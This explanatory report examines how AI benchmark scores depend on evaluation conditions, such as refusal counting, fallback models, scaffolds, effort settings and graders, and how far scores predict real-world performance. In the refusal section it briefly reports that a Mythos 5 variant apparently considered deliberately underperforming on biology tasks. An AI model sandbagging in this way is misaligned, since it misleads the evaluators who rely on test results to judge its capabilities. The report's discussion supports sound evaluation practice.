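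Most of the models that Zimmerman and colleagues tested did poorly on the hardest translation task, which uses mainly numbers and punctuation. On a scale where 1 means that the output closely resembles the correct translation, the median was 0.65 for Qwen in thinking mode, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Yet models from the same families score well on familiar tests. An OLMo model got 87.6% on GSM8K, and a Llama model got 81.3% on BIG-Bench Hard. Zimmerman and colleagues think that most of what people call reasoning involves using meaning abstractly. They conclude that at least some reasoning benchmarks probably lack construct validity, because their makers haven't shown that success requires reasoning.

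The conclusion is reasonable, and Bean and colleagues' review supports it, but the low translation scores add little support. With 15 or more rules to apply, occasional slips are enough to spoil a translation. The strange output also breaks into many more tokens than English, and Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model failed to understand a rule or understood it but couldn't produce the text. They also cite GSM-Symbolic, although newer models have largely overcome the weaknesses it found. Low scores on an unfamiliar task may reveal a gap in what a benchmark covers, but they can't show that a model got its high scores elsewhere without reasoning.

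## How test conditions change the measured capability

In June 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI published two GPQA Diamond scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 93.18% and 55.56%. Both used the same questions and answer key, but Vals AI had two ways of counting the questions that Anthropic's safety filters blocked. Smaller differences of this kind affect every benchmark, because a score measures a model under particular conditions. These conditions include elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and settings that evaluators use to draw out the model's performance.

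### How to count a refusal

Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but adds classifiers that block requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some kinds of AI development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that when a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal unless they have switched on the same fallback.

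More than half of the Diamond questions are about chemistry or biology, so the classifiers blocked a lot of them. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the 93.18% score, with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5 refused. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that counting refusals as failures moved the model from second place to 94th. Anthropic's own result for Mythos 5 completes the picture:

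| What answers the questions | Score | Who gets this |
|---|---|---|
| The model without these classifiers (Mythos 5) | 94.1% | Trusted partners |
| Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as fallback | 93.18% | App users, and developers who switch on the fallback |
| Fable 5 alone, with refusals as failures | 55.56% | Developers who keep the default setting |

The 94.1% score is the best measure of scientific ability. The classifiers screen a question before it reaches Fable 5, so a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered it. The 55.56% score measures what a developer gets by default, which is useful to anyone planning to build a chemistry tool. The 93.18% score also describes a real product, but it combines the abilities of two models.

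A score of 55.56% is 110 right answers out of 198, and 93.18% is about 184.5 (an average over several runs). If both scores come from the same runs, Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the right answers in the higher score. Either model could have given the 13.5 wrong answers, so Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered was between 89% and 100%.

Harding and Sharadin's proposal to count only genuine attempts would favour that last figure. But the blocked questions share a subject, so the rest are probably mostly physics, and a high score on them wouldn't show much about chemistry.

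In a more extreme case from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), fallback models helped Fable 5.1 with 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench. The score was 22.90% with their help and 10.69% when Vals AI counted those 195 tasks as failures. The lower score corresponds to 28 successes, so Fable 5.1 succeeded on 42% of the 67 tasks it did alone. All three figures are correct, but the 42% leaves out three quarters of the benchmark, and the tasks it leaves out may be harder.

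Artificial Analysis (2026) counted the fallback answers in Fable 5's scores. In the Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) run, Opus 4.8 took over on 9% of tasks, so up to nine points of the HLE score may come from that model's answers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic keeps all of the model's prompts for 30 days and the foundation didn't want to hand over its private questions.

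The refusal rate also varies with the software around the model. LatchBio, which tests models on biology tasks, found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time on one benchmark when it ran in a program called Pi, but only 16.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, so a score that includes refusals may soon be out of date.

A model may also underperform deliberately, in which case its failure would not be evidence of inability. Anthropic saw signs that a variant of Mythos 5 had considered doing this on a few biology tasks.

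### Prompts and software

Even for a simple multiple-choice test, evaluators have to choose a prompt and a temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Epoch AI compared four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond and found that no two give the model the same instructions. Their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. These differences weren't statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. The wording of the prompt seems to matter little for current reasoning models on simple tests.

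The software used to run a test affects the score much more when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. This software, often called a scaffold or harness, passes instructions to the model, runs its commands and returns the results. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, switching scaffolds changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Some conditions change without the evaluator's knowledge. Several companies may host the same open-weight model, and Epoch AI found that some of them returned empty answers or cut long ones short. In one case, a routing service failed to pass on the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model did equally well at all three reasoning levels. An evaluator who didn't notice would have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help.

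### Reasoning effort, token limits and tools

Extra reasoning often does help, but by very different amounts. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave models 544 easy prompts at different effort settings. The table shows accuracy on a single try and the average number of reasoning tokens:

| Model | Tokens, low effort | Accuracy | Tokens, highest effort | Accuracy |
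|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 | 96.9% | 9,852 | 96.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 | 94.9% | 204 | 97.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 125 | 91.0% | 2,951 | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 | 79.3% | 6,340 | 91.7% |

Companies count reasoning tokens differently, so the token figures are comparable only within a row. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is nearly 12 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 at low effort but less than two points behind at the highest setting, so the measured gap between them depends largely on the effort level.

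Tools raise scores too. Mythos 5 got 59.0% on HLE without tools, and 64.5% when it could search the web and run code. To stop it from looking up the answers, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss HLE and had another model read the transcripts. Answers evidently copied from such a source counted as wrong.

An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Mythos 5 appears to have improved on only the score without tools, but Mythos Preview's larger token budget may have hidden an improvement with tools. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a million tokens per question. According to a third-party summary of the earlier results, Mythos Preview had a limit of three million and could also condense its earlier text to make room for more. The summary also shows that the 64.7% on LLM Stats' HLE leaderboard was a score with tools.

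Several copies of a model can also share the work. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% when a lead copy could delegate tasks to other copies. The multi-copy setup also used more tokens, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of sharing the work from the effect of using more tokens.

### The choice of grader

DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, originally used Gemini 3 Pro as its grader. That model is no longer available, so Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic cites the DRACO paper's finding that a different grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the systems' ranking. Mythos 5's score of 86.4% can therefore be compared with other scores from the same grader, but not with those in the original paper.

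The rule for partial credit can affect the score even more. GDP.pdf tests whether models can extract information from long professional documents, and its graders check each answer against a list of conditions. Surge AI, which made the benchmark, counts an answer as right only if it meets every condition, and Fable 5 scored 29.8% under that rule. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 met 72.7% of the conditions on average without tools. The two runs used different software, and Anthropic couldn't reproduce Surge AI's numbers, but most of the gap comes from the rule. The stricter score is more relevant to someone who needs a complete and correct summary of a contract.

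### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Evaluators can also give a model several tries at each question. Suppose it succeeds on each try with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then in $k$ tries

$$P(\text{at least one success})=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad P(\text{all successes})=p^k.$$

Researchers usually call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k. With one try they are equal, but they soon move apart:

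| Success per try | At least one of 4 | All 4 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% | Under 0.01% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 41% | 3% |
| 97% | Over 99.99% | 89% | 61% |
| 99% | Over 99.99% | 96% | 85% |

A model that is right 97% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in four tries, but it has only an 89% chance of succeeding in all four. Measuring whether it succeeds at least once suits tasks where good answers can be recognised, such as proofs that a computer checks, while measuring whether it succeeds every time suits tasks where nobody checks, such as entering thousands of invoices.

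Independence between tries is a strong assumption. If a model always solves the same 97% of the questions and always fails the other 3%, both measures are 97% for any number of tries. The gap between the two measures on a real benchmark therefore shows how much a model's success varies from one try to the next.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this kind of consistency on tasks that most people find easy. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Others ask models to follow simple rules for rearranging text or to read a chart. The 544 prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original prompt and three variants that change details such as names or layout but should be equally difficult.

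They gave 18 models six tries at every prompt, without tools, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark the answers. If $c$ of the six are right, the estimated chances for four tries drawn from those six are

$$\text{pass@4}=1-\frac{\binom{6-c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}},\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum 4}=\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

If a model answers a prompt correctly in five of six tries, pass@4 is 100%. But only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four tries contain no wrong answer, so pass^4 is 33%.

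For a whole family, Kelly and colleagues consider four tries at each of the four prompts. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of these 16 answers is right, and family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 are. They call the difference the Family Reliability Gap. These are some of the results at each model's highest effort setting:

| Model | One try | At least one of 4 | All 4 | At least one of 16 in family | All 16 in family |
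|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Of the 18 models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest. The gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

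Kelly and colleagues go too far in concluding that lack of ability rarely explains leading models' failures on these tasks. They point out that the models solve nearly every family at least once, but that takes only one right answer in 16, on any of four different prompts, which is a very low bar. If tries on a single prompt were independent, Gemini 4 Neon would have a pass^4 of about 88%. It got 95.6% because its mistakes tend to fall on the same prompts each time. Across the 18 models, prompts that a model missed in all six tries account for about half of the shortfall in family pass^4. Missing a prompt every time looks more like inability than inconsistency, at least for that version of the task.

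Some variants may also be harder than intended. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but made few mistakes on the other three prompts.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More reasoning helped much less with these errors. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

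Refusals lower scores more under this measure because one failure makes the whole family count as failed. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on only 1.6% of its tries, yet its family pass^4 would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0% if refusals and other missing answers had counted as correct. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because a model has no good reason to refuse to count mugs. That is the right choice for testing dependability, but not for testing visual perception alone.

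The scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues, like HLE's organisers, kept only prompts that at least one of a few chosen models had failed. Most of the 18 models in the results, however, came out later.

The scores also don't show that people are more consistent. Four people tried each original prompt, and Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of them succeeded. On the original prompts in the families they kept, people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than GPT-6.2 Astra. If people's mistakes were independent, they would get all 16 answers right in only about 21% of families. Nobody has tested people that way, so the human equivalent of the 92.4% is unknown.

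### How large a difference has to be

Even if evaluators keep all these conditions fixed, a benchmark is only a sample of the questions they could have asked. For a score of 93% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.93\times0.07}{198}}\approx1.8\text{ percentage points},$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 89% to 97%. Running the test again reduces the luck of individual answers, but it doesn't add any questions.

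If two models both score about 93% and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points. A difference is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is at least about five points, or ten questions. Vals AI's scores of 93.18% for Fable 5 and 93.43% for Fable 5.1 differ by half a question, so they are no evidence of progress. The fall to 55.56% is far too large to be due to chance.

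Evaluators can often learn more by comparing two models question by question. Suppose model A gets 184 right and model B 175. If A solved 12 questions that B missed, and B solved 3 that A missed, chance would produce a split at least this lopsided about 4% of the time. If the numbers were 22 and 13, the gap would still be nine questions, but chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 18% of the time. Evaluators need the individual answers to make this comparison, which is a good reason to publish them.

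Statistical error and unreported settings also limit checks on whether developers exaggerate their scores. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results with published scores for eight models, one from each developer, and found no significant differences. Seven of the developers had reported their own scores, which were about one point higher than Epoch AI's on average. With standard errors of two to three points, the comparison could have detected large exaggerations but not small ones. Epoch AI attributed the larger, ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to differences in settings, but couldn't identify them because evaluators often don't report their prompts and temperatures.

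### What a reported score must state

A reader needs the following to interpret a score or reproduce it:

- The exact model, its effort setting, the date, and the app or hosting company that supplied it.
- The full prompt, the temperature, any tools or scaffold, and the limits on tokens and time.
- The version of the benchmark and the number of questions.
- The number of tries per question, and whether the score is an average, at least one success or success every time.
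- The grader and the rule for partial credit.
- The number of refusals, cut-off answers and technical errors, how the evaluators counted them, and whether another model stepped in.
- The standard error.

Some evaluators already publish most of their test conditions. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI gives the whole prompt, including the number of tokens after which a model must submit an answer (660,000), the 30-second limit on each Python calculation and the versions of the software libraries. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* specifies five tries per question at a temperature of 0.6, with the answer options in a fixed order and the score averaged over all tries.

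Vals AI's June 2026 result for Fable 5 was 93.18% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with a margin of 1.94 points. Fable 5 ran at maximum effort, with a temperature of 1 and up to 128,000 output tokens, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. Counting those refusals as failures lowers the score to 55.56%.

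## What high scores predict outside the test

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of paid freelance projects, it matched a human professional's work only about 21% of the time. The two results are compatible, because a high score can support three different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
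|---|---|---|
| The model will do as well on new items of the same kind | It will solve other Tier 4 problems | Scores on fresh items, written and selected the same way |
| It will do well on other kinds of task | It will also be good at chemistry | Scores on those tasks, beyond what general capability would predict |
| It will do well in real use | Clients will accept its work | Outcomes measured in real use |

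Benchmark makers seldom collect the third kind of evidence. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

### New items of the same kind

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes benchmark scores as a mixture of memorised text, generalisation within the kind of data a model trained on, and reliance on surface patterns. Memorised answers are useless on new items, so the best evidence of how a model will perform outside the test is its score on questions that developers have never seen, with varied wording. For example, when Cheng and colleagues rewrote the AIME 2024 problems, average accuracy fell from 84% to 70%, and the lower figure is the better forecast for next year's competition.

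A benchmark score predicts performance on similar questions that were selected in the same way. A score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) predicts performance on other questions that models from 2024 failed, which is a much more unusual category than expert questions in general.

Rankings are usually more stable than percentage scores when models are tested on new items. In the ImageNet reconstruction, models lost accuracy but kept their order, and Freiesleben and Zezulka add that newer, more accurate models lost less. Someone who only wants to pick the best model can therefore rely on weaker evidence than someone who needs to know how often it will fail.

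### From one kind of task to another

Rankings can also carry over to different tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a study of 16 ImageNet models whose ranking stayed almost the same on other image-classification tasks. Their accuracy scores carried over badly, and even slight corruption of the images could make accuracy drop sharply.

Language models' scores are correlated across benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) can predict a model's missing scores from its known ones. But this may only mean that some models are better at nearly everything. To show that a particular benchmark adds information, researchers have to control for general capability.

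They can do this with a partial correlation. If $x$ is the benchmark, $y$ the other task and $z$ general capability, then

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Suppose a commonsense benchmark correlates 0.70 with success at a new task, and both correlate 0.80 with general capability. The partial correlation between the benchmark and the task, controlling for general capability, is (0.70 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17. Nearly all of the benchmark's predictive power therefore comes from general capability, which any other broad test would also measure.

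*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) applies this check to commonsense benchmarks, controlling for model size, model family and scores on other benchmarks. It also tests whether a relationship found in some model families predicts results in a family left out of the analysis. False Beliefs and TRIP, a test of everyday physical reasoning, did best on both checks. Several other benchmarks were revised versions of older ones, but the changes hardly affected the ranking of models or improved the predictions.

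### Rating what each question demands

Correlations between whole benchmarks can't tell anyone which questions a model will get right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, try to predict this from the questions themselves. They rate each item on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more:

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
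| Capabilities (11) | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Everyday life, natural sciences, applied sciences, formal sciences, social sciences and humanities |
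| Other sources of difficulty (2) | How unusual the item is, and how long it would take a competent person |

A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. The scale for how unusual an item is was included because a model may have seen common items in training. The time scale separates long tasks from difficult ones, since ten simple additions take longer than one but don't require better arithmetic.

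GPT-4o produces the ratings by following a written description and three examples for each level. To check them, five of the researchers rated 900 samples, 50 for each scale. Three people rated each sample and discussed large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting human ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually regard 0.7 as good.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models on 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each model and scale, they plotted the success rate at each level of demand, using only items that were no more demanding on any other scale. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the points. As in item response theory, the model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

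Unlike accuracy, this ability score shouldn't depend on the mix of items. Llama 3.1 405B had an accuracy of 62% on the items used for its natural science curve and an ability of 4.3. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest items, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, so its ability would still be 4.3. The ability estimate also uses only that model's answers, unlike an estimate from item response theory.

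### One item, worked through

The problem about Natalia's clips asks for half of 48 and then a sum. Suppose that it has the demands that Zhou and colleagues give for a typical GSM8K item. They can be compared with the abilities of DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model:

| Scale | Demand of the item | Ability of the model | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
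| Logical reasoning | 1 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Learning and abstraction | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The model's abilities are well above what the item requires on every scale, and the item's other demands are low, so the model should succeed. It would probably still succeed if its quantitative ability were 3, but would probably fail if it were 1.

The olympiad-level problems in OlymMATH Hard typically have demands of around 4 and sometimes 5 on these scales, so the margins are small or negative. The model's actual accuracy was 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. Both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, but someone who saw only one score could conclude that the model reasons well or that it can hardly reason at all, depending on the benchmark.

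The model scored 59.1% on GPQA, slightly below its 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, even though GPQA demands less reasoning. According to the ratings, this is because GPQA also requires knowledge of the natural and applied sciences. This supports the view that GPQA scores depend on both reasoning and knowledge.

The same mixing appeared throughout the 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues say a benchmark should include a wide range of levels on the scales it is meant to measure, and low levels on the rest. None of the 20 did well on both counts. For instance, one set of civil service exam questions is meant to test logical reasoning, but its items vary more in the knowledge they require than in the reasoning.

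### How well the ratings predict

For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each of the 15 models instead of comparing abilities and demands by hand as above. A random forest is a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, and here it predicted a model's success on an item from the item's 19 numbers. They compared it with two methods that use the question's text: a random forest given averaged word representations, and a retrained Llama model.

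The next table shows the chance that the method gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the model solved than to one it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The averages give more weight to more accurate models. The last column comes from a much simpler method, in which Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

| Items to predict | 19 numbers | Retrained Llama | Word representations | One difficulty rating |
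|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

The demand ratings predict results best when the benchmark is new, which is when a forecast is most useful. The predicted probabilities were also accurate to within about 4 percentage points on average, even on new benchmarks. A model's overall accuracy can't be used to rank items by how likely the model is to answer them correctly, because it gives every item the same probability.

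The advantage over a single difficulty rating is much smaller on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks, and nearly all of it comes from older kinds of model. Per-model results in an earlier version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, make it possible to separate the two groups. With equal weight for each model, the averages on new benchmarks are:

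| Models | 19 numbers | One difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nine without built-in reasoning | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Six reasoning models | 0.70 | 0.69 |

For reasoning models, 18 carefully written scales sorted items from an unfamiliar benchmark barely better than one crude question did. This is a serious limit because today's leading models all reason at length. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard items and gaps in the combinations of demands that the 20 benchmarks cover. Without items that the strongest models fail, no one can learn where those models' abilities end. More data could fix both problems, but nobody knows yet whether that would restore the scales' advantage.

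Other limits concern the scales and the items:

- The levels are supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can solve an item of level $l$. But one item rated 2 asks for the new length of a 4 by 6 cm picture after someone enlarges it to 10 cm wide. Surely more than one person in ten can work out that it is 15 cm. Zhou and colleagues say that proper calibration is still to come.
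- They removed more than a quarter of the original items, including those that seemed to have faulty answers and those on which two grading models disagreed. Real requests don't come cleaned up like this, so predictions for them may be worse.
- All the items are text questions with definite answers. The scales don't cover images or work with tools, and all the models tested date from early 2025 or before.

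The choice of GPT-4o as rater seems to matter less. With ratings from DeepSeek-V3 instead, the figure for new benchmarks was 0.74.

### Do scores track real outcomes?

Every result so far uses scores on one test to predict scores on another. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) comes closer to showing whether scores predict performance outside tests. Language models predicted how real business ventures would do before anyone knew the results. The study measured how well each model's predictions correlated with the outcomes, then compared those correlations with 19 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, HLE and LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. HLE scores appeared to be the most closely related to how well the models predicted.

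The study sensibly uses outcomes that no model could have memorised, but its evidence about HLE is thin, and the researchers call this part exploratory. With 19 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8. The three benchmarks probably also correlate with one another, so HLE's contribution is hard to separate from that of general capability. Choosing a model for investment advice by its HLE score would be premature.

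### Medical advice

A model's ability to answer a question correctly doesn't guarantee that a person using it will reach the correct answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read descriptions of everyday medical situations and said what condition might be responsible and what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a doctor. Some could ask GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

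| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with a model did no better than the control group on either question. In the transcripts, people left out important symptoms, and models didn't always mention the right condition. When a model did mention it, people didn't always include it in their answer.

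This is unusually clear evidence because the models and medical situations were the same in both rows. Missing medical knowledge or leaked test questions can't explain a fall from 95% to below 35%. The study also found that neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how badly real people would do. Simulated patients are a popular substitute for real ones because they are cheap, but a language model playing a patient may describe its symptoms more completely than a worried person would.

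The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking follow-up questions. Someone would have to run the study again with people to find out, because a higher score on a medical exam wouldn't show it.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of human work in total. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

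In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, so that score was a poor guide to professional ability. Common failures included corrupt files, missing parts and poor-quality work, none of which a four-option science question can test for.

Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work 41.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each did so about 21% of the time. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also score almost the same on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, at 58 and 57, so the index was accurate about their relative performance. But a client could not have inferred from a score of 58 that the work would be acceptable about one time in five.

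The rise is strong evidence that models have become better at real work, so the general claim that AI can only pass exams looks out of date. It doesn't mean that a model could take over 41% of freelance jobs, because the projects exclude work that depends on talking with the client, and a business also has to pay someone to find the 59% of results that aren't good enough.

### Open mathematical problems

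If high scores on very hard questions reflect mathematical ability, strong models should also be able to solve problems that aren't on any test, and in 2026 they did. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, which had a sign error. Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

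Memorisation and clues in the answer options cannot explain a new proof. The model also seems to have had little help, since it usually received a single prompt for each problem, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). This is about the best evidence of mathematical capability available outside a test.

Mowshowitz also gives the number of problems the model attempted, about 4,000. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them:

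$$\frac{372}{4000}\approx 9.3\%.$$

Without the 4,000, a reader could mistake the 372 for a sign that the model solves most open problems. The 9% isn't a general success rate, because it counts partial progress and depends on which unsolved problems OpenAI chose. OpenAI's released models had nearly reached the top of FrontierMath by then, and those high scores correctly suggested that new mathematics was within reach, but they couldn't be used to predict how much.

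### Why exam scores and work come apart

Four explanations are common, and they fit the three cases to different degrees.

**Human interaction** best explains the medical result, because people were the only thing that changed. It can't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, where the agents work alone.

Missing skills are a better explanation for weak results on animations and building plans. Producing either takes visual judgement and careful file handling, which text exams hardly test. Ability may have carried over so well from FrontierMath to open mathematics because, apart from requiring a proof, open problems need few skills that FrontierMath doesn't test.

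**Long tasks** resemble long answers marked all-or-nothing, since one mistake can spoil the whole result. If every freelance project took 20 independent steps, the scores on the Remote Labor Index would correspond to these success rates per step:

| Agent | Projects completed | Success per step |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21% | 92.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 95.7% |

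If a mistake at any step fails the whole task, raising accuracy per step by about 12 percentage points can be enough to raise the success rate on a multi-step task from near zero to 41%. Scores on short questions are therefore a poor guide to when such a jump will happen. Real agents can notice and fix their mistakes, so these figures are only an illustration.

Whether a high score predicts success outside the test depends on the task's length and on whether failed attempts can be thrown away. A mathematician working on a long proof can make many attempts and keep the one that works, particularly if a computer checks it, but a client who orders one animation needs that one to be good.

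**Training aimed at the benchmark** can raise a score more than it raises the ability. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) compares public benchmarks to school exams that everyone prepares for, and concludes that scores remain useful but need auditing. Such training probably explains some of the gap between exam scores and everyday performance, but it can't explain the medical result, and the proofs show that high mathematics scores didn't come only from preparing for the test. Developers now quote the Remote Labor Index when they launch a model, so it is exposed to the same problem.

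*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) adds another reason, which is that most benchmarks mark answers as right or wrong and ignore how bad the wrong ones are. Suppose two models each process 100 invoices and get five wrong. The first is off by a dollar each time, while the second is off by a dollar on four invoices and by $10,000 on the fifth. Both score 95%, but the first model's errors cost $5 and the second's cost $10,004. To choose between them, a company has to record the size of the errors, preferably by testing the models on its own invoices and having its own staff check the results.
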